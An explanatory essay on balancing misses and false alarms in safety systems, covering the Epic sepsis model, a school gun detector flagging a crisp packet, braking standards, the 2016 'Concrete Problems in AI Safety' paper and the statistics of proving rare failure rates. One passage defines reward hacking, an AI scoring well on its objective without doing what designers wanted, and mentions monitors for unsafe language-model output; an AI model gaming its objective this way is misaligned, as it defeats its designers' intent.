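The model missed 67% of sepsis cases (a recall of 33%), yet it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if each patient set off only one alert.

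Many of the correct alerts would also have given doctors no new information. Wong and colleagues found that only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly. If only those patients could have benefited from an alert, the model flagged 38 people for each of them.

A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but it would have flagged more than 18% of stays, and the scores did not separate the two groups well enough to make that worthwhile. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Wong and colleagues described this as substantially worse than Epic had reported.

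Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a case of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital has to settle on a definition before it can count the cases a model misses. The results also apply to the version that Michigan used in 2018 and 2019. Epic has since reworked the model so that hospitals can train it on their own patients, so the error rates measured at Michigan are a poor guide to how the new version will perform at another hospital.

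Wong and colleagues warned of alert fatigue, but a retrospective study can only measure the number of alerts, not whether staff stop responding to them. A simple calculation shows how much the response matters. If staff act on a share $h$ of alarms, whether real or false, the share of hazards that anyone deals with is

$$(1-m)\,h$$

where $m$ is the model's miss rate. Lowering the threshold reduces $m$, but it also produces more false alarms, which may reduce $h$.

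System B from the earlier sections caught 95 of 100 hazards and raised 1,998 false alarms. Suppose that every thousand false alarms lead staff to ignore another 10% of all alarms. Staff would then act on about 80% of B's alarms and deal with 76 hazards. If a higher threshold caught only 88 hazards but cut the false alarms to 500, staff would act on 95% of the alarms and deal with about 84. The higher threshold would raise the system's miss rate from 5% to 12%, but fewer hazards would go unaddressed because staff would ignore fewer alarms.

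The calculation assumes that staff ignore real and false alarms equally often. If they can tell the two apart at a glance, they miss fewer hazards when they ignore some alarms. But then they have information that the developers should try to give the model.

### Armed police and a bag of crisps

Having a trained reviewer check each alarm should limit the harm from false ones. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, did this with Omnilert's software, which searches security-camera images for guns. Safety staff looked at every alert and either cancelled it or confirmed it and called the police.

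On 20 October 2025 the software raised an alert about a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, the alert went out at 7.04 p.m. and the reviewers had cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7.23. According to the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the police came with guns drawn, made the student and three friends kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

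Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture of the student's hand. Anyone doing that on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators could not verify that staff had received the promised in-person training, because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

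The investigators found no racial bias and attributed the alert to the position and movement of the student's hand, not to the bag. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have involved the police if the boys had been white, and no one can answer that by examining the software.

The schools had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as 99% of alerts being false positives, but an alert can be correct without needing a police response, for instance if the gun belongs to an officer. Still, most of the alerts were probably false. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If that rating were a calibrated probability, nine in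 ten alerts with the same rating would show a real gun, which is hard to reconcile with the overall record.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer for the students put the number of false alarms in the county at 12 a day. That is one side's figure in a lawsuit, but it illustrates how a low error rate can produce a heavy workload. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alarm about once every two years. That is a low rate for one camera, but the reviewers and principals receive the alarms from all of them.

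The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK lists Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal and police officers among the defendants. The students want damages and an order barring the schools from using the software until they improve their training and procedures. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general's account suggests that she overlooked it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

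Tangermann reported in *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun* that Omnilert defended its system as having "functioned as intended" despite the false positive. The company later told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This argument for a low threshold relies on reviewers to limit the harm from false alarms. At Kenwood the reviewers did their job within two minutes, but the alert did harm because it had also gone to people who weren't supposed to act on it.

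Tolerating false alarms does not ensure that a system catches real guns, either. In January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert's software. He killed another student and then himself, and the software did not detect his handgun. Omnilert's chief executive said that the system had not failed to recognise the gun, because the cameras could not see it. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* describes a lawsuit in which a survivor argues that the company knew or should have known about its product's limits.

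For the school, this was still a false negative, because a gun was there and nobody received an alert. But if the company's explanation is right, the threshold did not cause the miss, since no setting can detect a gun that does not appear in the picture. A lower threshold would have produced more alerts about phones and crisp packets and still missed this gun.

### Testing for both errors

Regulators can make it harder for designers to reduce one type of error by neglecting the other. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did this for automatic emergency braking in 2024, when it issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 for new cars and light trucks.

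Most of the tests check for misses. In some, the car approaches a vehicle that is standing still, moving slowly or braking, and must avoid touching it. The test speeds go up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing and 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. In others, the car, travelling at up to 65 km/h, must avoid touching a dummy pedestrian that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, sometimes in the dark.

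Two tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks, and then between two parked cars. A radar can mistake either for an obstacle. The automatic system fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more.

A car cannot pass both sets of tests by never braking, which fails the first, or by braking for everything, which fails the second. A car with Uber's one-second delay would also struggle to pass the pedestrian tests, because at 60 km/h it would travel nearly 17 metres in that time. A manufacturer that wants to avoid needless braking therefore has to improve the detector rather than just delay braking.

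The limit on false alarms is much the weaker of the two. A car can pass on the steel plate and between the parked cars and still brake hard for a plastic bag or the shadow of a bridge. The standard does not set a maximum number of false activations per thousand kilometres, and a handful of runs on a test track could not verify one. (The number of kilometres needed to verify a rate is a problem of its own.)

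The rule as published gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The main carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025.

### The price of one more false alarm

The simple threshold rule, $q > 1/(1+r)$, uses a fixed ratio $r$ of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If a missed gun is the worst possible outcome and $r$ is very large, the rule sets the threshold close to zero. If the rule also accounts for how people respond to alarms, the threshold is no longer close to zero.

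Suppose again that people act on a share $h$ of alarms, and that each extra false alarm reduces that share by a small amount $s$. The system is already correctly flagging $TP$ hazards. An extra alarm on a case with hazard probability $q$ is useful only if the hazard is real and someone acts, so its expected benefit is $q\,h\,C_{FN}$. If the alarm is false, it has its direct cost $C_{FP}$, and people also miss $s \times TP$ of the hazards that the system has flagged correctly. The extra alarm is worth raising when

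$$q\,h\,C_{FN} > (1-q)\left(C_{FP} + s\,TP\,C_{FN}\right)$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1}{h\,r} + \frac{s\,TP}{h}$$

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the penalty for a miss grows, but the second contains no penalties. The alarm's benefit and its damage are now both measured in missed hazards, so a larger penalty for a miss increases them equally.

With the hypothetical numbers for B ($h$ = 0.8, $s$ = 0.0001 and $TP$ = 95), the second term is about 0.012. The threshold is therefore about 0.013 at a cost ratio of 1,000, compared with 0.001 under the simple rule, and about 0.012 at a cost ratio of a billion. Setting the threshold below about 0.012 adds alarms that cause more missed hazards than they prevent, however severe the consequences of a miss.

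The value of $s$ is invented and would be hard to measure. It could be close to zero for a machine that brakes whenever it receives an alarm, or for reviewers with plenty of time. It is probably larger for a nurse with a full ward. The direct cost $C_{FP}$ can also change with the number of alarms. Three reviewers can easily cancel a dozen alerts a day, but with several hundred they will take longer over each one, which gives a principal or a police officer more time to act before the cancellation arrives.

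The cost of a false alarm therefore depends on how many others there are and who has to deal with them, so the cost ratio is not constant. A ratio that designers estimated when there were ten false alarms a day may be badly wrong when there are a hundred, so they need to estimate it again whenever they lower the threshold, add cameras or cut reviewers.

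## What Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016

Designers can re-estimate a cost ratio only if they know how often the system is wrong. False alarms are fairly easy to count, because a car brakes or a reviewer cancels an alert. A miss may leave no record until someone gets hurt, and if the system gives its wrong answer with high confidence, nobody has a reason to check it.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five research problems related to accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The problems were side effects that the system's objective ignores, reward hacking (scoring well on the objective without doing what the designers wanted), oversight that is impractical to provide often, dangerous experiments during learning, and distribution shift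 (conditions in use that differ from those in training).

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues argue about errors that nobody notices, whether misses or false alarms, mostly in the passages on exploration and distribution shift. They do not use the terms "false negative" and "false positive" or compare which error is worse, so the paper does not support the claim that machine learning needs formal guarantees because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

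### Confident errors on unfamiliar data

Amodei and colleagues start with speech recognition, which some of them had worked on. A system trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. They argue more generally that when the data in use differ from the training data, a system may perform badly while its scores indicate good performance.

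One of their examples is a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no one flags the case for a human. Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a doctor. On 1,000 familiar scans the classifier makes 50 errors, and the doctor sees 40 of them. On 1,000 scans from a new machine it makes 150 errors, but only 30 have low confidence. The number of errors has tripled, and the number that reach patients unreviewed has gone from 10 to 120. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the paper.)

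In another example, a system that controls a power grid wrongly concludes, with high confidence, that a region is short of electricity, and overloads the grid by sending more. The system makes both a false positive error, by detecting a shortage that doesn't exist, and a false negative error, by failing to predict the overload.

Amodei and colleagues also warn that a learned safety check, such as a vision model that confirms a route is clear, can fail silently on unfamiliar data. If a driving system and its check each miss 5% of hazards independently, only 0.25% of hazards get past both. If they miss the same hazards, for example because both fail in fog, 5% get past both, as many as without the check.

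Amodei and colleagues conclude that better ways of detecting such failures, and ultimately "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen", seem critical to safe and predictable systems. They are asking for a known failure rate, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that failures never happen.

In a conversation with the risk researcher Seth Baum, which appears in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei said he had become interested in finding "some theoretical basis for guaranteeing that something bad won't happen". He also talked about Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas after training mostly on pictures of white people. He thought it should have detected that the pictures were unlike its training data and been much more cautious about labelling them. But he ended the conversation by recommending empirical, testable work as the best way to make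 progress.

### The covariate-shift assumption

Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution $p_0$ and the deployment distribution $p^*$. Developers have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and few or no labels from $p^*$. They want the model to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly.

A common way to estimate performance on $p^*$ is to assume *covariate shift*:

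$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct answer. The mix of inputs can change, but the probability of each answer for a given input must stay the same. Developers can then weight each labelled example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ to calculate the expected error rate in use.

Suppose 90% of the test driving for system B, the hazard detector from the earlier sections, took place by day, but half the driving after deployment is at night. Hazards are equally common at both times, and nothing else changes. B missed 5 of 100 test hazards, 3 of the 90 by day and 2 of the 10 at night. To match the driving after deployment, each night example gets a weight of 5 and each daytime example a weight of about 0.56, which raises the estimated miss rate from 5% to about 11.7%.

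That estimate depends heavily on ten night hazards. The 95% confidence interval for the night miss rate alone runs from about 3% to 56%. If the test had included no night driving, there would be no estimate. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of this method is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close.

Their more serious objection is that the covariate shift assumption is both very strong and untestable. It fails whenever the same input becomes more or less likely to be a hazard. If a school opens beside a road, for example, the same blurry shape on the verge is more likely to be a child. Elkan's correction for a new base rate handles this case, but only if hazards and harmless cases each look the same as before. If they do and the base rate has changed, the covariate shift assumption must be false, except for inputs that were already certain to be hazards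 or certain to be harmless. Developers have to choose between the two assumptions, which can give different estimates of the same miss rate.

Engineers can check whether the inputs have changed, because the cameras record them. To check whether the same inputs still indicate a hazard, they need correct labels from actual use, and a missed hazard is the kind of case nobody has labelled. Elkan's assumption is easier to test, because it implies that the inputs in use are a mixture of the old hazard inputs and the old harmless ones. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong. Amodei and colleagues note the general advantage of testable assumptions, but warn that methods that model the inputs this way are fragile when the model is wrong.

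"Untestable" is slightly too strong, since a developer can pay people to label a random sample of cases from real use. But if one case in a thousand is a hazard, people labelling 10,000 cases will see only about ten hazards.

Some assumption is still unavoidable. A kind of object that never appeared in training might always be a hazard, or it might never be one. The labelled training data and the unlabelled data from use could be identical in both cases, so no method could use them to tell which is true. Yet a system that never flags the object would always be wrong about it in the first case and always right in the second. The objection to assuming covariate shift therefore works best as an argument for assumptions that people can check.

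Amodei and colleagues discuss one alternative that estimates only how often a model is wrong. Suppose three detectors make independent errors, and detector $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whether or not a hazard is present. Detectors $i$ and $j$ then agree with probability

$$a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

The three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies, so developers can solve for all three without labels, provided each detector does better than guessing. But if fog blinds all three detectors at once, they will agree on wrong answers and the calculation will show high accuracy, so developers will again get no warning of the failure.

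### Contracts, reachability and the worst case

Some of the 2016 authors found it helpful to think of machine learning "with contracts". In ordinary software, a contract states what a piece of code will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. The contract for a square-root function guarantees a correct root for any number that isn't negative, and the program that calls the function can check the number first. Most machine-learning systems have only an implicit contract that they will work well if the data they are used on have the same distribution as the training data. Amodei and colleagues call this contract extremely brittle, because the condition is hard to check and rarely true.

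They wanted contracts that ask less of the world. Their simplest example is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements:

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v, \qquad E[v \mid x] = 0$$

The error $v$ can have any distribution as long as it averages zero for every input. This is enough to identify the correct weights $w^*$, which remain the best weights even if the mix of inputs changes. Unlike the covariate shift assumption, this one requires only that the average output for each input stays the same. But the relationship must also be linear, which is unrealistic for detecting pedestrians in images. Amodei and colleagues ask whether such methods can work beyond simple situations.

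*Reachability analysis* offers a different kind of guarantee. Engineers work out the states from which a machine can still get back to safety, and the learned controller may do whatever performs best as long as a known, conservative controller could always bring the machine back. For example, a helicopter descending at 10 m/s that can slow down at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so the learned controller can keep diving until the helicopter gets close to that height. This guarantee no longer depends on the training distribution, but it does depend on an accurate model of the physics and an accurate height reading. If a learned vision model supplies the height, distribution shift is a problem again.

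Designers of real robot helicopters could often use a cruder method, hard-coding the helicopter to climb whenever it got too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all. But they doubt that anyone could list every way a power grid or search-and-rescue operation could go wrong, and they call a more principled approach essential.

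Amodei and colleagues come closest to discussing errors of unequal severity when they cover *risk-sensitive criteria*. A learning system normally maximises its average reward. A risk-sensitive one might instead optimise the worst case, keep the probability of a very bad result below a limit, or accept a lower average in return for less variation. Suppose one driving policy loses 1 unit of reward on every trip, while another loses nothing except on one trip in 20,000, when it causes a crash and loses 10,000 units. The second has the lower average loss, at 0.5 units per trip, but a limit of one crash in a million trips rules it out. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks. The methods also change only the system's objective. They don't guarantee that it will stay under the limit in use, which is again uncertain when the data shift.

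Amodei and colleagues give formal proofs much less space. They praise an "impressive and successful" effort to verify the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but add that formal verification is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. In the passage on reward hacking, they say verifying parts of a system is likely to be valuable, and suggest that a small, highly reliable core might keep the rest in check. They favour proofs where engineers can get them, but do not make them a condition for using machine learning.

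### From the 2016 text to a case for guarantees

The argument that Amodei and colleagues actually make has four steps:

1. Systems in use will meet data that differ from their training data.
2. On such data, a learned system can be wrong with high confidence.
3. Confident errors can get past human reviewers and learned safety checks.
4. Developers therefore need ways to detect these failures, and statistical assurances about how often they happen.

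A case for formal guarantees in safety-critical systems needs further premises, which other writers have supplied:

5. A miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.
6. A low average error does not show that severe errors are rare.
7. Where a failure would be catastrophic, developers must use methods that guarantee safety, either strictly or with a stated probability.
8. Such methods are available for the system in question.

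*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) justifies a provable limit on missed warnings on the grounds that a needless warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missed one can be catastrophic. Autor and colleagues reason the same way about pneumonia.

Varshney made the case against relying on averages in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), five months before Amodei and colleagues' paper. It distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and defines safety as reducing both for harmful events. Training a model to minimise its average error deals only with risk. The data may come from the wrong distribution, or contain no examples from some regions, where the model's predictions then depend on built-in assumptions rather than evidence. A common precaution is to send cases near the decision threshold to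 a human. Varshney argues that distance from the threshold means very little in a region with no training data, which helps explain how a model can be both confident and wrong. Varshney therefore recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a human.

Varshney also observes that an average error rate is a poor guide to a small number of uses. If B's true miss rate is 5% and a site has only ten hazards, B has a 40% chance of missing at least one and about a 9% chance of missing two or more. A news website choosing headlines can average its errors over millions of clicks, and those errors do little harm. A model that diagnoses a handful of patients makes too few predictions for its errors to average out, and they can do real harm. For such uses, he recommends paying more attention to the maximum error than to the average.

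*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) goes further and calls formal methods essential where failure would be catastrophic. It cites NASA, which spends about $30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program to 0.01 errors per thousand lines, when 15 to 50 is typical. That is about 4 errors instead of at least 6,000. The figures show that very careful engineering can make failures rare at a high price, but not that formal proofs were responsible.

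Amodei and colleagues themselves doubted the premise that suitable methods exist. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) supports that doubt, arguing that a property can't be verified if nobody can formulate it properly, a problem that faster computers won't solve. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems.

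A guarantee also has to fit the problem. The simplest statistical guarantees assume that the data have not changed, so they don't cover the failures that Amodei and colleagues were worried about in 2016, which arise when the data do change. These guarantees may be well worth having, but citing the 2016 paper in support of them reverses its argument.

### Two crashes, a film contest and a cancer adviser

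In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 categories with real failures. They looked at exploration, side effects and oversight, but not reward hacking or distribution shift.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes to illustrate the exploration problem, because carmakers who gather data on public roads expose other people to the risks of an unfinished system. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe write that the official cause was the company's "inadequate safety culture". This overstates the finding, because the NTSB treated Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

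The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a month before Amodei and colleagues published their paper. A Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. It gave no warning and did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but investigators found that he had relied on it too much and that Tesla's use of the steering wheel to check his attention was ineffective. Raji and Dobbe conclude that in both crashes people's failure to engage with the safety features mattered more than how the features worked.

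That is only partly convincing. The Tesla gave no warning, which is very close to the failure that Amodei and colleagues feared, and a detector that recognised the truck might have saved the driver however inattentive he was. But the two crashes expose a weakness in the 2016 argument. Detecting that a system is in a situation it can't handle helps only if someone is ready to take over, and Amodei and colleagues say little about whether that person will be paying attention.

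Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, which exposed subscribers' private viewing records. After a privacy lawsuit, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. They add that developers of facial recognition need millions of people's faces for training and testing. These harms come from building a model, so even a perfect guarantee about its errors would not prevent them.

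On oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe IBM Watson's cancer adviser at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which cost $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe present the project's shutdown as a result of this, but the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017, so the drug cannot have been the reason.

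They recommend studying real cases, looking for mistakes in everyday engineering as well as in theory, and giving the people affected a say in what counts as safe. This matters for guarantees because a guarantee covers only what its writers chose to specify. For example, a bound on the miss rate of Uber's detector would not have made managers check on their operators.

### What became of the requests

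Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the 2016 authors, returned to the subject with Hendrycks and Carlini in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It groups problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and external safety, which covers threats such as cyberattacks on the surrounding software. Distribution shift, a problem from the 2016 list, now falls mostly under robustness and monitoring. Robustness means performing well on unusual inputs, such as a stop sign on a T-shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring means detecting when a model faces inputs it cannot handle reliably.

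Unlike the 2016 paper, the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues mentions both false negatives and false positives. They want detectors with high recall, and with a low false-alarm rate to prevent alarm fatigue. They report that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as abnormal. They would like better proofs that models resist deliberate attacks, but for overall safety they rely on several imperfect layers of protection rather than one guarantee.

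Some of the 2016 requests have since been met, at least in part:

- Amodei and colleagues wanted toy environments in which careless agents come to harm, and Leike and colleagues released a set in 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Raji and Dobbe cite.
- Statistical assurances now exist for some monitors, including one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) that keeps the risk of missing an unsafe output from a language model at a chosen level, at the price of more false alarms.
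- Since 2017 researchers have proved properties of some neural networks, which goes some way towards the verified parts that the 2016 authors hoped for.
- For systems already in use, the NSF workshop report describes monitors that check behaviour against formally stated safety properties, a step towards contracts that people can test.

Amodei and colleagues' most ambitious request was for a single method that could estimate or bound a model's performance on new kinds of data across many tasks. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues still described calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. No method can fully meet the request without assuming something about how the new data relate to the training data. Developers who don't want to rely on such an assumption have to collect data from actual use, label them and count the failures.

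## How much testing can show about rare failures

Estimating a failure rate is harder when a test produces no failures. The system may be extremely safe, or the test may have been too short to reveal a failure.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability $p$, which stays the same, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

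$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure probability could still be 3%. For 99% confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7.

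When engineers measure the miss rate of a hazard detector, only the hazards count as trials. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 hazards without a single miss. If one case in a thousand contains a hazard, someone has to collect and label about 3 million cases to find them. (The rule also assumes that the alarm threshold was fixed before the test. Developers who choose it from the same data need a different calculation.)

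### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials, and $t$ hours without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/t$ failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known target for a failure rate, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in a civil airliner. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

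The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

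The exception is a system that seldom has to act. A flight-control computer processes at least ten inputs a second, so a test at normal speed takes as long as the flying it represents. If a system handles one input a month and engineers can test ten a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 16 days instead of over a million years. Emergency shutdown software for a nuclear reactor is a more practical example. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for such software. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free simulated demands would support that figure, provided they resembled real emergencies. At one a minute, they would take three weeks.

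### Deaths per mile

There were 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or only 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they compare well with that rate. All their figures use 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
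|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figure comes from the rule of three: if no failures occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

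Requiring no deaths over that distance would also often fail cars that are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so a car as safe as they are would pass only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74%. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same bound rises to about 435 million miles.

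Measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. Showing a 20% improvement takes even longer, since the test must distinguish two similar rates. A car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the 11-billion-mile test in the table. Kalra and Paddock also calculated a 5-billion-mile test, which the same car would fail half the time. Showing a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

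Large improvements are much easier to show. Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for them because it approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which fits poorly when very few deaths are likely. For a car that is 90% safer, the formula gives about 70 million miles, although even a car with no deaths would have to drive 275 million. An exact calculation gives the safer car about a 92% chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death. Driving that far would still take a fleet of 100 cars 20 years, but a company with thousands of cars could do it much faster.

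### Repairs and backup versions

Engineers usually fix the faults they find in testing, so Butler and Finelli estimated how long a program would have to be tested and repaired to reach the reliability target for a ten-hour flight. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the time programmers had removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to this improvement and estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

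The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example, a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

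Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of the three should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then establish this rate with a much shorter test of each version.

But the assumption that versions fail independently needs its own evidence. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and rate the system over 300 times safer than it was. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so versions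 written by people who never spoke to each other will still fail on the same ones.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence but cannot confirm it at the level an airliner needs. Engineers therefore had to either accept weaker targets or give up measuring whether they had met the strict ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but includes a caution that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

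### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate that will be correct in at least 95% of tests, but it does not give the probability that a particular system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know how likely the system is to keep working, which is what a user would ask. Bayesian statistics can provide that probability, but the calculation has to start from an opinion about the failure rate before the test.

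They started as close to ignorance as they could, treating every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, low rates are more plausible than high ones, and the probability density for $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

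If $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance of no failure is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, a tester needs 19,000 hours without a failure. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

This starting point also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below $3/t_0$, so the two approaches agree. It treats rates between 0.1 and 0.2 failures per hour as far more likely than rates below one in a million, so it is not neutral. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about such details, but say that doing so cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

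A more favourable prior opinion of the system can close the gap, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion rather than from the test. In the simplest version of the model, an engineer can credit the system with $b$ imaginary failure-free hours before the test. After $t_0$ hours of testing without failure, the median time to the next failure is $b + t_0$. If the target is a median of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the engineer must start with 999,000 imaginary hours.

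### Credit for earlier evidence

The best reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that engineers usually have some evidence besides test results. They may have proved part of the design correct, or built similar systems that worked well. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them use this evidence without specifying how likely every possible failure rate is. They need only state, for example, that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$, and the method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

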